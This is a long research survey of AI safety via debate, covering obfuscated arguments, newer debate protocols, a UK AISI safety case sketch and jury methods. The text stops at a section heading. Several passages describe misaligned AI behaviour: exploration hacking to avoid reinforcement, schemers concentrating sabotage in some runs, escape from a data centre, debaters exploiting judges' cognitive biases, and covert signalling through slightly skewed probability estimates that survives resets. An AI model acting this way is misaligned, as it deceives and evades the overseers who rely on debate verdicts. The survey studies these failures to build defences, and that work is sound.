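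They found that occasional wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Suppose the debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfectly reliable judge, and that *k* of the verdicts are wrong. For some problems, any learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, *k* wrong answers lead to about *k* mistakes plus some smaller terms. If *d* = 10 and *k* = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes when learning through debate and about 140 in ordinary learning, ignoring constant factors.

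Lechner and colleagues also question whether the two sides should always be opponents. They constructed a case in which opposed debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, however long they continue, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters do better because they can choose the arguments that will teach them the most about the judge, instead of trying to win each round. But this result assumes that cooperating debaters both want to find the truth, and two real AI models that cooperated might simply agree on whatever pleased the judge.

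They also show that if the critic wants only to limit its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because a perfect proposer could beat it in every round anyway. Even a critic that accepts everything therefore counts as optimal, and in one simple example this leaves the proposer with a permanent one-in-four chance of giving the wrong answer. The remedy is to judge the critic only on rounds it could have won. Practical training partly avoids the problem by rewarding the critic for beating the imperfect proposer it faces. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did see small models settle into uninformative play, but these had only a billion parameters and may have been too weak to debate properly.

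These results describe worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. DeepMind's judge made many mistakes and the proposer still improved, so debate training can tolerate some of them. But a judge's mistakes in training are unlikely to be harmless random noise, because either player gets more reward when it finds a way to cause one.

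## Why can an honest debater lose, and can better rules prevent it?

An honest debater can lose to a liar even if the judge never makes a mistake. Researchers discovered how this can happen by having people debate one another, and much of the theory of debate since then has been an attempt to write rules that prevent it.

### Debates about physics

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It set the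 bar this high because it wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a small statistical one.

The first debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. The team therefore added rules one at a time, each to counter a particular trick. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, lists the results.

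| Trick | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters make separate claims and objections, and one disputed claim becomes the whole subject of the next round |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a phrase in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question for ever | Choosing the next subject costs a debater part of the score |
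| Exaggerating a probability | The score depends on how accurate each debater's probabilities are |

As an example of the last rule, suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored the debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities. The dishonest debater then gains 0.03 bits when the claim is true but loses 7.6 bits when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12 bits.

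Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water spills, because the bubble was already displacing water. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not change. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack, and the honest one had too little space to explain the switch to a judge who found the subject confusing.

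Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what was said later, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attacks the claim that displacement increases if the copy says yes, or the claim that water spills if it says no. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

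Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters had to approximate this. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to where the disputed phrase first appeared, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. In another version, they brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

The team gave up statistical comparisons with simpler methods to try out rules faster, so the evidence for each rule is mostly the participants' experience.

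### Flaws that nobody can find

One trick still worked under all these rules. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a dishonest debater could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The honest side could still offer the perpetual-motion argument, but the judge would then have to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

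Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It meets five conditions:

1. The conclusion is false, and both debaters know it.
2. Only a few of the steps are wrong.
3. There are too many steps to find a wrong one by checking at random.
4. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong.
5. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that someone should be able to find the flaw if there is one.

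Suppose the ledger of the council's 4,096 invoices contains one copying mistake of £500,000 that nobody has located. Alice defends the ledger's total of £9.2 million. Both debaters know from bank records that the council spent £8.7 million, but neither has time to go through the invoices. Alice splits the total into two subtotals from the ledger, and they add up. Bob knows that one subtotal is wrong but not which, so he has to guess. He has to guess at every later split too, and after twelve splits in all, his chance of having reached the bad entry is one in 4,096. If he misses it, the judge looks up an invoice, finds that Alice's figure is correct and decides that Bob was lying.

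Bob could argue from the bank records instead. But Alice can reply that his argument must also contain a mistake she can't locate, perhaps a missing account or a payment for something else. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is wrong somewhere. Every step of Bob's argument is correct, but so are 4,095 of the 4,096 entries in Alice's, so a judge who checks a handful will see no difference.

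A dishonest debater can deliberately hide a false statement among many others. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, either A itself or, if A is true, the implication. She can split each claim again in a similar way and still have only one false statement in total, so after ten rounds it is one of 1,024.

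As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for all the physics questions they studied. They looked for features that would distinguish dishonest arguments, such as length, but honest arguments were long too. One honest argument had around 30 steps when it was less than half finished. The debaters' probabilities for individual steps differed by at most four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. However, Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

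This problem does not arise in the 2018 theory, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any flaw. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A liar could say that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. A debater with unlimited power would find a factor and dispute the false half of the claim, but a real debater can only guess which half is false. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for a prime. An argument about icebergs has no such obvious sign that a flaw could be hard to find.

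The problem also affects true claims. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance after seeing thousands of patients. To convince a layperson step by step, the doctor would need a much longer argument with a different structure, and might not be able to find a mistake in it. A model could be in the same position if it has learned concepts that its judge lacks.

Task decomposition has the same problem. In iterated amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of sub-questions that includes some the model cannot answer. The person receives a plausible answer to every sub-question and combines them. According to Barnes, the person cannot always tell such a set from a good one without going through the entire tree. Amplification has no debater who gains by hiding the mistake, but a model that guesses can produce the same result by accident.

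Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if there were one. That is the case if the argument is short or so robust that only many mistakes could overturn it. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the argument short enough for the debaters to search. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the entire argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, Bob would compare every entry with its invoice instead of guessing, which would be tedious for a person but easy for a model.

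"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have limited work to do. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

The method also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters read the study. Alice wins if the share who consider it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

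Small errors in such estimates can add up over thousands of steps, so the proof requires a conclusion that is not too sensitive to them. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point for each human judgement, it must change by at most *K* points for the final answer. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would surely use far fewer, but the theorem guarantees only that the number does not grow with the length of the argument.

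The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that it covers only problems whose full argument a person could check, given enough time. That includes a long legal contract, because someone could read every clause, but not a game with 10²⁰ possible lines of play. The original proposal was attractive because a debate could settle a question about such a game by following one line of play without writing out the rest. Doubly-efficient debate gives up this ability in order to offer honest debaters a guarantee they can use in practice.

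### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back the splitting but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
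3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the main claim. If Bob's figures have moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses the same amount. If they have moved the other way, she loses.
5. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the next round is about that.
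6. When a claim is small enough, the judge settles it, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with the judge's answer.

For example, Bob might first give a claim a 20% chance of being true and then give sub-claims probabilities that imply 70%. If Alice had said that 20% was too low, she gains in proportion to the 50-point difference.

Suppose Alice splits the faulty ledger into ten sections, one of which contains the mistake. Bob says that the total is certainly wrong and that each section has a 90% chance of being right. These statements are consistent, because he expects exactly one section to be wrong. Alice now has to show that one of his estimates is off. If she says that 90% is too low for section 4 and the judge checks it, she gains 0.1 if the section is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. Her average gain is

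0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing from a mistake she can't locate. She also loses the reward she would have received at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, so she would have done better to admit that the total was wrong.

### When a true argument is too fragile

The weakness appears when Alice is honest. If all ten sections are right, a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities. Alice can pick any section and prove him wrong, but she gains only 0.1. If each section has ten parts, Bob can spread his false doubt more thinly, and she gains only 0.01. The rules compensate by increasing the rewards at each level, but that works only if there is a limit to how thinly Bob can spread the doubt.

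The stability condition sets this limit. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The ledger total is right only if all ten sections are right. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the total can have up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10. A conclusion supported by two thirds of a large set of studies is more robust, with a ρ of 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

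An honest Alice wins if she has a stable way to split the claim and knows the answers to all the sub-claims. An honest Bob wins on average even if Alice's split is unstable, so the method errs by rejecting true arguments, which is safer than accepting false ones. But the method excludes most mathematical proofs, because one wrong step in a proof invalidates the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use probabilities for the rest.

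The guarantee is also weaker than the one Irving and colleagues had aimed for. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob, the follower, then chooses the best reply. For each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob can beat it, but a different strategy may require a different Bob. The theorem also holds only on average over many questions, and its conditions are strict. To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time when ρ is 4 and there are three levels, stability can fail on at most one question in 25,600, and Alice can fail to know the answer on at most one in 25,600.

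Another difficulty is how much work Bob must do. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. For *q* = 10, that factor is about a billion, so each split must have very few parts. The proof also finds Bob's strategy by correcting his estimates against the right answers, which nobody has in a real case. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to the best reply.

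In online comments, Irving adds that Alice and Bob need access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would have. If Alice were a different or stronger model, she could use arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot. The theory is also hard to get right. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, then joined Brown-Cohen in designing a simpler protocol.

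### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable problems without needing probabilities from Bob. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then object that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round, with more important ones more likely to be picked. In the last round, the judge checks whether Alice's answer is right.

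Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that it is if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. She says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob does not need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has a chance of at least

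17 / 66 ≈ 26%

of finding a lie. For any claim that rests on two thirds of a set of papers, the chance is at least 1/4. Ten random checks would expose a false claim about 94% of the time.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single lie would be enough to change the result. A random check would have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it, so Bob objects and she loses, even if all 50 papers are sound and she is right.

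This makes the 2020 conclusion about random checks a rule of the debate. An obfuscated argument either depends on every step, so Bob can reject it without finding the flaw, or needs so many false steps that a random check is likely to hit one.

The savings are large when an argument has several levels. Suppose each paper's conclusion rests on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those rests on 99 more, with two-thirds of the evidence in support at each level.

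| Levels, *d* | Average number of runs needed to catch a lie, at most 4*ᵈ* | Claims at the bottom of the tree, 99*ᵈ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |

With three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 300 runs would catch it more than 99% of the time. Each run needs one human check, so people would make about 300 checks instead of almost a million. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human check in total, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 claims and Bob would have to search them.

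Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee. It holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. A developer training models would still get a weak signal. If Alice lies in a three-level debate, she may get away with it in 63 runs out of 64, so her result would be only slightly worse than if she had told the truth.

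### What better rules cannot do

The same paper proves that no other rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that a debater or judge can ask how people would answer a question but cannot use any knowledge of how they reach their answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, any reliable method needs a number of those questions proportional to ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 questions. For an argument in which all 99 parts matter at each level, it needs more than 776,000.

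The count includes questions that Bob answers by predicting human judgement, so giving that work to a machine does not avoid the limit. Further progress on fragile arguments would require some assumption about the structure of human judgement. The classical single-prover results rely on access to the inside of the computation, which for a person would mean something like reading the code of their mind. Li and colleagues think such access is implausible, but leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

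Chen and colleagues give two examples of helpful structure in their work on single provers. In the first, if a result would survive errors in 1% of the human answers, the judge can spot-check on the order of 100 answers, however many the computation used. This is a special case of the stability that Li and colleagues require. In the second, if human judgement followed a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula, one question would be enough. A database can be converted into that form, but there is little reason to think people's opinions about a contract or a research plan can be.

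### How little the judge has to read

A judge's time depends on how much of the debate has to be read as well as on how many debates there are. Debate query complexity, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in February 2026, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. For a calculation of *s* logical steps, it is at most

log₂ *s* + 3

A trillion steps therefore require only 43 bits, compared with 23 for a million. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

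This is also close to the minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose what to read at random lowers that minimum only to about 17 bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not address obfuscated arguments. A judge who needs to read only 23 bits will still reach the wrong verdict if Bob cannot find the faulty step. A bit of a formal calculation is also not much like a sentence in a research paper, which the judge may need a page of context to understand.

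### Rules without a trial

None of the papers on these protocols reports a trial with language models or people. The doubly-efficient debate researchers used Lean to check their theorem about uncertain human judgements, but this confirms only the proof, not the assumptions behind it. The paper on query complexity lists experiments with language models as an open problem.

In a suggested experiment on prover-estimator debate, one model would propose and defend a solution, and both models would then estimate how likely each step of the argument is to be true. Comparing their estimates would show where they disagree. The estimates could come from the probabilities the models assign to the words "true" and "false", or from having each model answer several times.

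A useful test would also need questions on which obfuscated arguments are possible. Such arguments caused little trouble in the 2023 debates about stories, but a short quotation often settles a question about a story. Irving thinks that experiments since 2018 have been too small or too simple to detect the problem, and hopes for more debates between people and for datasets designed to elicit it.

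## What would a working debate guarantee?

To make an AI system safe, debate would need more than rules that stop a liar from hiding a flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes what else it would need. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose.

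The sketch is about a model that does AI research inside the company that built it, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Another copy gives advice but cannot run code. The tasks exclude value judgements, and UK AISI assumes that the model is not extremely superhuman.

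| Premise | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Human input is good enough | A liar winning through mistakes that judges share |
| Honesty wins under the rules | A false argument winning because nobody can find its flaw |
| Training reaches that honest outcome | Debaters settling into a dishonest style of play |
| The debaters explore enough | A model avoiding a winning move so that training cannot reinforce it |
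| Training continues while the model is in use | A model behaving well in training and differently afterwards |
| Single errors are tolerable | The few remaining errors causing a disaster |

The argument depends on all six being true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be only 53%. UK AISI does not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

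### Reaching honest play and staying there

UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The sketch compares this debate with M, a hypothetical process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each one. M would take far too many resources to run. The developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and also that M's answers are true.

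M could be wrong even if every judge were careful. A debater could switch between two senses of a word, as in the iceberg debate, and judges who each see only one sub-claim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination could expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine the two.

Developers can see when more training stops helping the debaters, but this doesn't prove that the debaters have found the best strategy. In the DeepMind experiment, both debaters stopped improving while the proposer's answers were still less accurate than those of a model trained with the answer key.

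One possible cause is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain kind of security hole, so training could never reward it for doing so. To look for this, developers could freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If Bob starts winning much more often, the original training missed strategies he could have used. Developers could also sample many answers from a model they trust and use them to estimate how much reward the trained model should have been able to earn.

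UK AISI does not know how to get reliable evidence of this kind, and expects that it will require new ways of looking inside models. It prefers this problem to detecting scheming directly, because missed reward is easier to define than bad intentions. That is an advantage only if the reward is trustworthy. If the judge is easy to fool, a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to fool it.

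A model may also have debated honestly only to get through training, or may face questions after deployment that are unlike any it trained on. In the sketch, the model therefore debates every answer and action during deployment and is regularly retrained on the results. Debate would then take resources for as long as the model is in use, whereas Kenton and colleagues plan to discard the critic after training.

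### When judges share a mistake

UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest premises to establish. Random errors should average out over a long training run, but systematic errors won't, because a debater can learn what triggers them. AI judges already err more in one direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of wrong solutions made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models, task and format.

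In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters could exploit human biases. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks: anchoring the reader on an early claim, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or padding its argument. The side using the trick was right in some debates and wrong in others.

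The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Those people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the trick moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average trick. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, and over far more attempts, so a trained debater could exceed that figure.

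Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference could reflect an even larger bias, or it could come from the stories themselves, since there were only four and the same side always spoke first in each.

An honest debater could use these tricks too, which might cancel out the liar's advantage, but Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used them. Even if the advantage did cancel out, developers would be training the honest side to manipulate people, and judges would have more distractions to ignore. Directing judges' attention might be a better remedy. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although those who focused on physical evidence may simply have read more carefully.

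### What a jury can correct

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. How much a jury helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies:

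variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

Here *K* is the number of judges, ε is each judge's chance of being wrong, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. It follows that *K* judges are worth only as much as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent judges, and a hundred are worth just under two. In the study itself, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

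How the scores are combined matters if one judge fails badly. *RoPoLL*, another study of AI juries, shows that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount if scores are unbounded, while more robust methods tolerate corruption in up to half the jury. For example, if four judges give a proof 2 out of 10 and a fifth is fooled into giving it 10, the average rises to 3.6 but the median stays at 2. No way of combining the scores will help if all five judges are fooled.

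A useful jury therefore needs members with different weaknesses. Choosing people of different ages and political views may not be enough, because they may all be too impressed by long answers. In jury experiments by Carro and colleagues, diversity helped. Outvoted judges in panels of different AI models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, while those in panels of identical models gave up right answers more often. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained the debaters to find the errors that the judges still shared.

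### Letting the critic overrule people

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed changing the rules of debate instead. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may therefore overrule human answers on up to that fraction of questions.

Suppose Alice's case needs a majority of 41 human judgements, and 30 support her. She still wins if Bob can overrule nine of them, because 21 remain, but she loses if he can overrule ten. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her case would survive errors in any set of judgements that Bob is allowed to overrule.

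It is difficult to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. If people are wrong about 1% of a million everyday questions, all 41 questions in Alice's debate could be among the 10,000 they get wrong, especially if debaters learn to steer towards such questions. An allowance of 1% would also let Bob overrule all 41, so Alice could never win, and the method would be safe but useless. Developers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters put to people, which they can record. But these questions may be so strange that there is little reason to expect people to get 99% of them right.

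Bob also has to decide in advance which questions he will overrule. Otherwise he could reject any question that hurts him. A list covering every possible question would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob before the debate, asking it whether to overrule each question as it comes up, and resetting it every time. Developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal beforehand, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

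In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving suggested that developers could pay teams of experts to spend longer on some questions and see how often the ordinary answers were wrong, provided they knew which questions to sample. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", because it sets the margin by how high ε can go before progress stops rather than by what is safe.

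### What a few errors can do

Even if debate works, some wrong answers will get through. These errors are acceptable in the sketch because it covers only low-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

The sketch names three dangers: sabotaged research, malicious code and the model's escape from the data centre. It works through only the first. Suppose the model takes 2,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and it would need ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. It will average two bad actions per run, and if they occur at random, about one run in 21,500 will contain ten or more.

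But UK AISI wants the argument to hold even against a very competent schemer, which would not act at random. It could take ten bad actions in one run in five and none in the others, and the average would still be two. A low error rate is therefore much less reassuring if the model can choose when to make its errors. Resetting the data centre should make it harder for separate runs to coordinate, but does not stop a model from deciding to misbehave in one run in five.

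The developers would also run several debates on each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing one debate, its chance of passing ten independent debates is about six in a million. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all ten about 60% of the time, so the developers would lose a lot of good work. If the false paper passes because of a weakness that the judges share, the debates are not independent, and its chance of passing all ten could be as high as 30%.

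The argument does not cover high-stakes settings, where one error could be catastrophic and retraining would come too late. UK AISI suggests debating possible actions before the model takes them, but is far from confident that this would be enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify deploying a system that already exists, whereas established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism, because its authors wrote it years before it would be needed and use its gaps to choose their research. Still, an engineer in one of those industries would probably start with the three dangers, while the sketch reaches them last and leaves two for later.

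### True answers with a hidden aim

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, but a debater can answer correctly while pursuing another goal. Suppose the council asks whether it can afford a tram line, and the true answer is yes. Alice could prove this from any of 40 true facts about costs, and she picks the ones that make a particular contractor look reliable. She wins, all her statements are true and the verdict is right, but the council now favours that contractor for reasons unrelated to its question.

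Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe this mathematically. Alice maximises

*U* = Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures how well she does at the official task, Ψ measures how far she advances her hidden aim, and λ is how much she cares about the hidden aim. She must also keep Φ above an acceptable level. If many arguments would win the debate, she can choose the one that best serves the hidden aim.

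They apply this to a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates a series of probabilities. The judge has to allow small errors because human answers vary. In the least sensitive case described earlier, with *K* = 1, her estimates can be off by about 0.17 percentage points before they fail the judge's check. Alice can nudge each estimate slightly up or down to reveal something about a fact unrelated to the question, without changing who wins. The information she conveys grows with the square of the nudge's size and in proportion to the number of rounds, until she has revealed everything about that fact.

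The cross-examiner can compare Alice's estimates over several rounds and object if they are consistently skewed in the same direction. This limits how far she can skew them, but gives the judge more work. It also addresses only this way of conveying information, not the selective use of true facts in the tram example.

The result is a proof about an idealised debate, and Holland and colleagues measure only how much the transcript reveals, not whether anyone notices or acts on it. The result still exposes a gap in the safety case, which relies on resetting the data centre to keep runs from coordinating. Information hidden in one copy's papers could survive the reset if a later copy of the model reads them.

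UK AISI had already listed the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem, and it worried about research papers that mislead without stating anything false. Its best reply is that a model proven to make few errors is probably close to well-intentioned in general. That is plausible for a model whose errors are accidental, but Holland and colleagues' debater makes no errors that count under the rules.

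### What researchers expect from debate

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defends debate as the best reward signal that a model's own abilities can provide, which is a more modest claim than a guarantee. He argues that if a model can find a flaw in an answer, a copy of it rewarded for finding flaws should report it, and no other method could get more out of the same model. The main objection is that the judge also has to understand the flaw. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that models detect some flaws that they fail to put into words. Developers still have to use some reward, and debate could be the best one available but not safe enough to rely on.

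Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that existing schemes will work without substantial new ideas. UK AISI agrees that much better techniques are needed, since its sketch has no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking and there is no evidence yet that real questions are stable enough for prover-estimator debate. It disagrees about how to find them, and thinks incremental progress is possible and valuable. Greenblatt's doubt seems well supported for now, because supplying the missing pieces would take more than refining methods that already work.

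Other researchers treat oversight as a matter of degree and trade-offs. Engels and colleagues estimated a probability of success that falls as the gap between the models widens, and Irving's second way of choosing ε trades safety against useful work. UK AISI says that a real safety case should use probabilities and combine debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour. If the debate argument had a 53% chance of being sound and an independent argument had a 50% chance, there would be a 77% chance that at least one was sound. But the arguments may not be independent, because a model capable of fooling the judges might also recognise the tests.

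Christiano, who helped devise both debate and amplification, thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview, the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. The UK AISI sketch is meant for that kind of work, since its model would do AI research. If debate could make such a model trustworthy enough, debate would not need to work on every later system.

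The deepest disagreement is about whether the problem can be solved in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align advanced AI, debated Irving at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expects aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and that Irving, now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. A better protocol would not fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the safety case also requires a company to keep paying for debates, retrain its model on schedule and discard papers that fail. UK AISI suggests regular outside checks to confirm that the company does this.

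## Where do the implementations depart from the proposals?

The table marks which features of the 2018 proposals appear in each group of experiments. A dash means that the feature does not apply.

| Feature | Decomposition trials | Debates with human judges | Debates with untrained models and AI judges | Trained debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | | | | |
| Training to near-optimal play | – | Absent | Absent | Partial |
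| Free choice of answer | – | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Recursion to a checkable claim | – | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Verdicts from human judgement | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial |
| Open-ended questions | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Decomposition** | | | | |
| Little context needed for each step | Partial | – | – | – |
| Repeated training on amplified answers | Partial | – | – | – |
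| Errors do not compound | Partial | – | – | – |
| Help with evaluation grows with the model | Partial | – | – | Partial |

Some features count as partial because only one or two experiments in the group had them. The human debates about physics narrowed each dispute to a single claim, but the later debates about stories did not. Guan and Hou trained only very small models under the prover-estimator rules, which split claims into sub-claims. Researchers have run the full amplification loop only on computational puzzles.

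The newest training experiments include other proposed features in a weaker form. The proposer chooses its own answer, but the critic loses if it agrees. The critic is a copy of the proposer, so it improves as the proposer does. Recursive reward modelling calls for help that improves in this way, but here the help goes to an AI judge instead of a person.

### Narrowing the dispute

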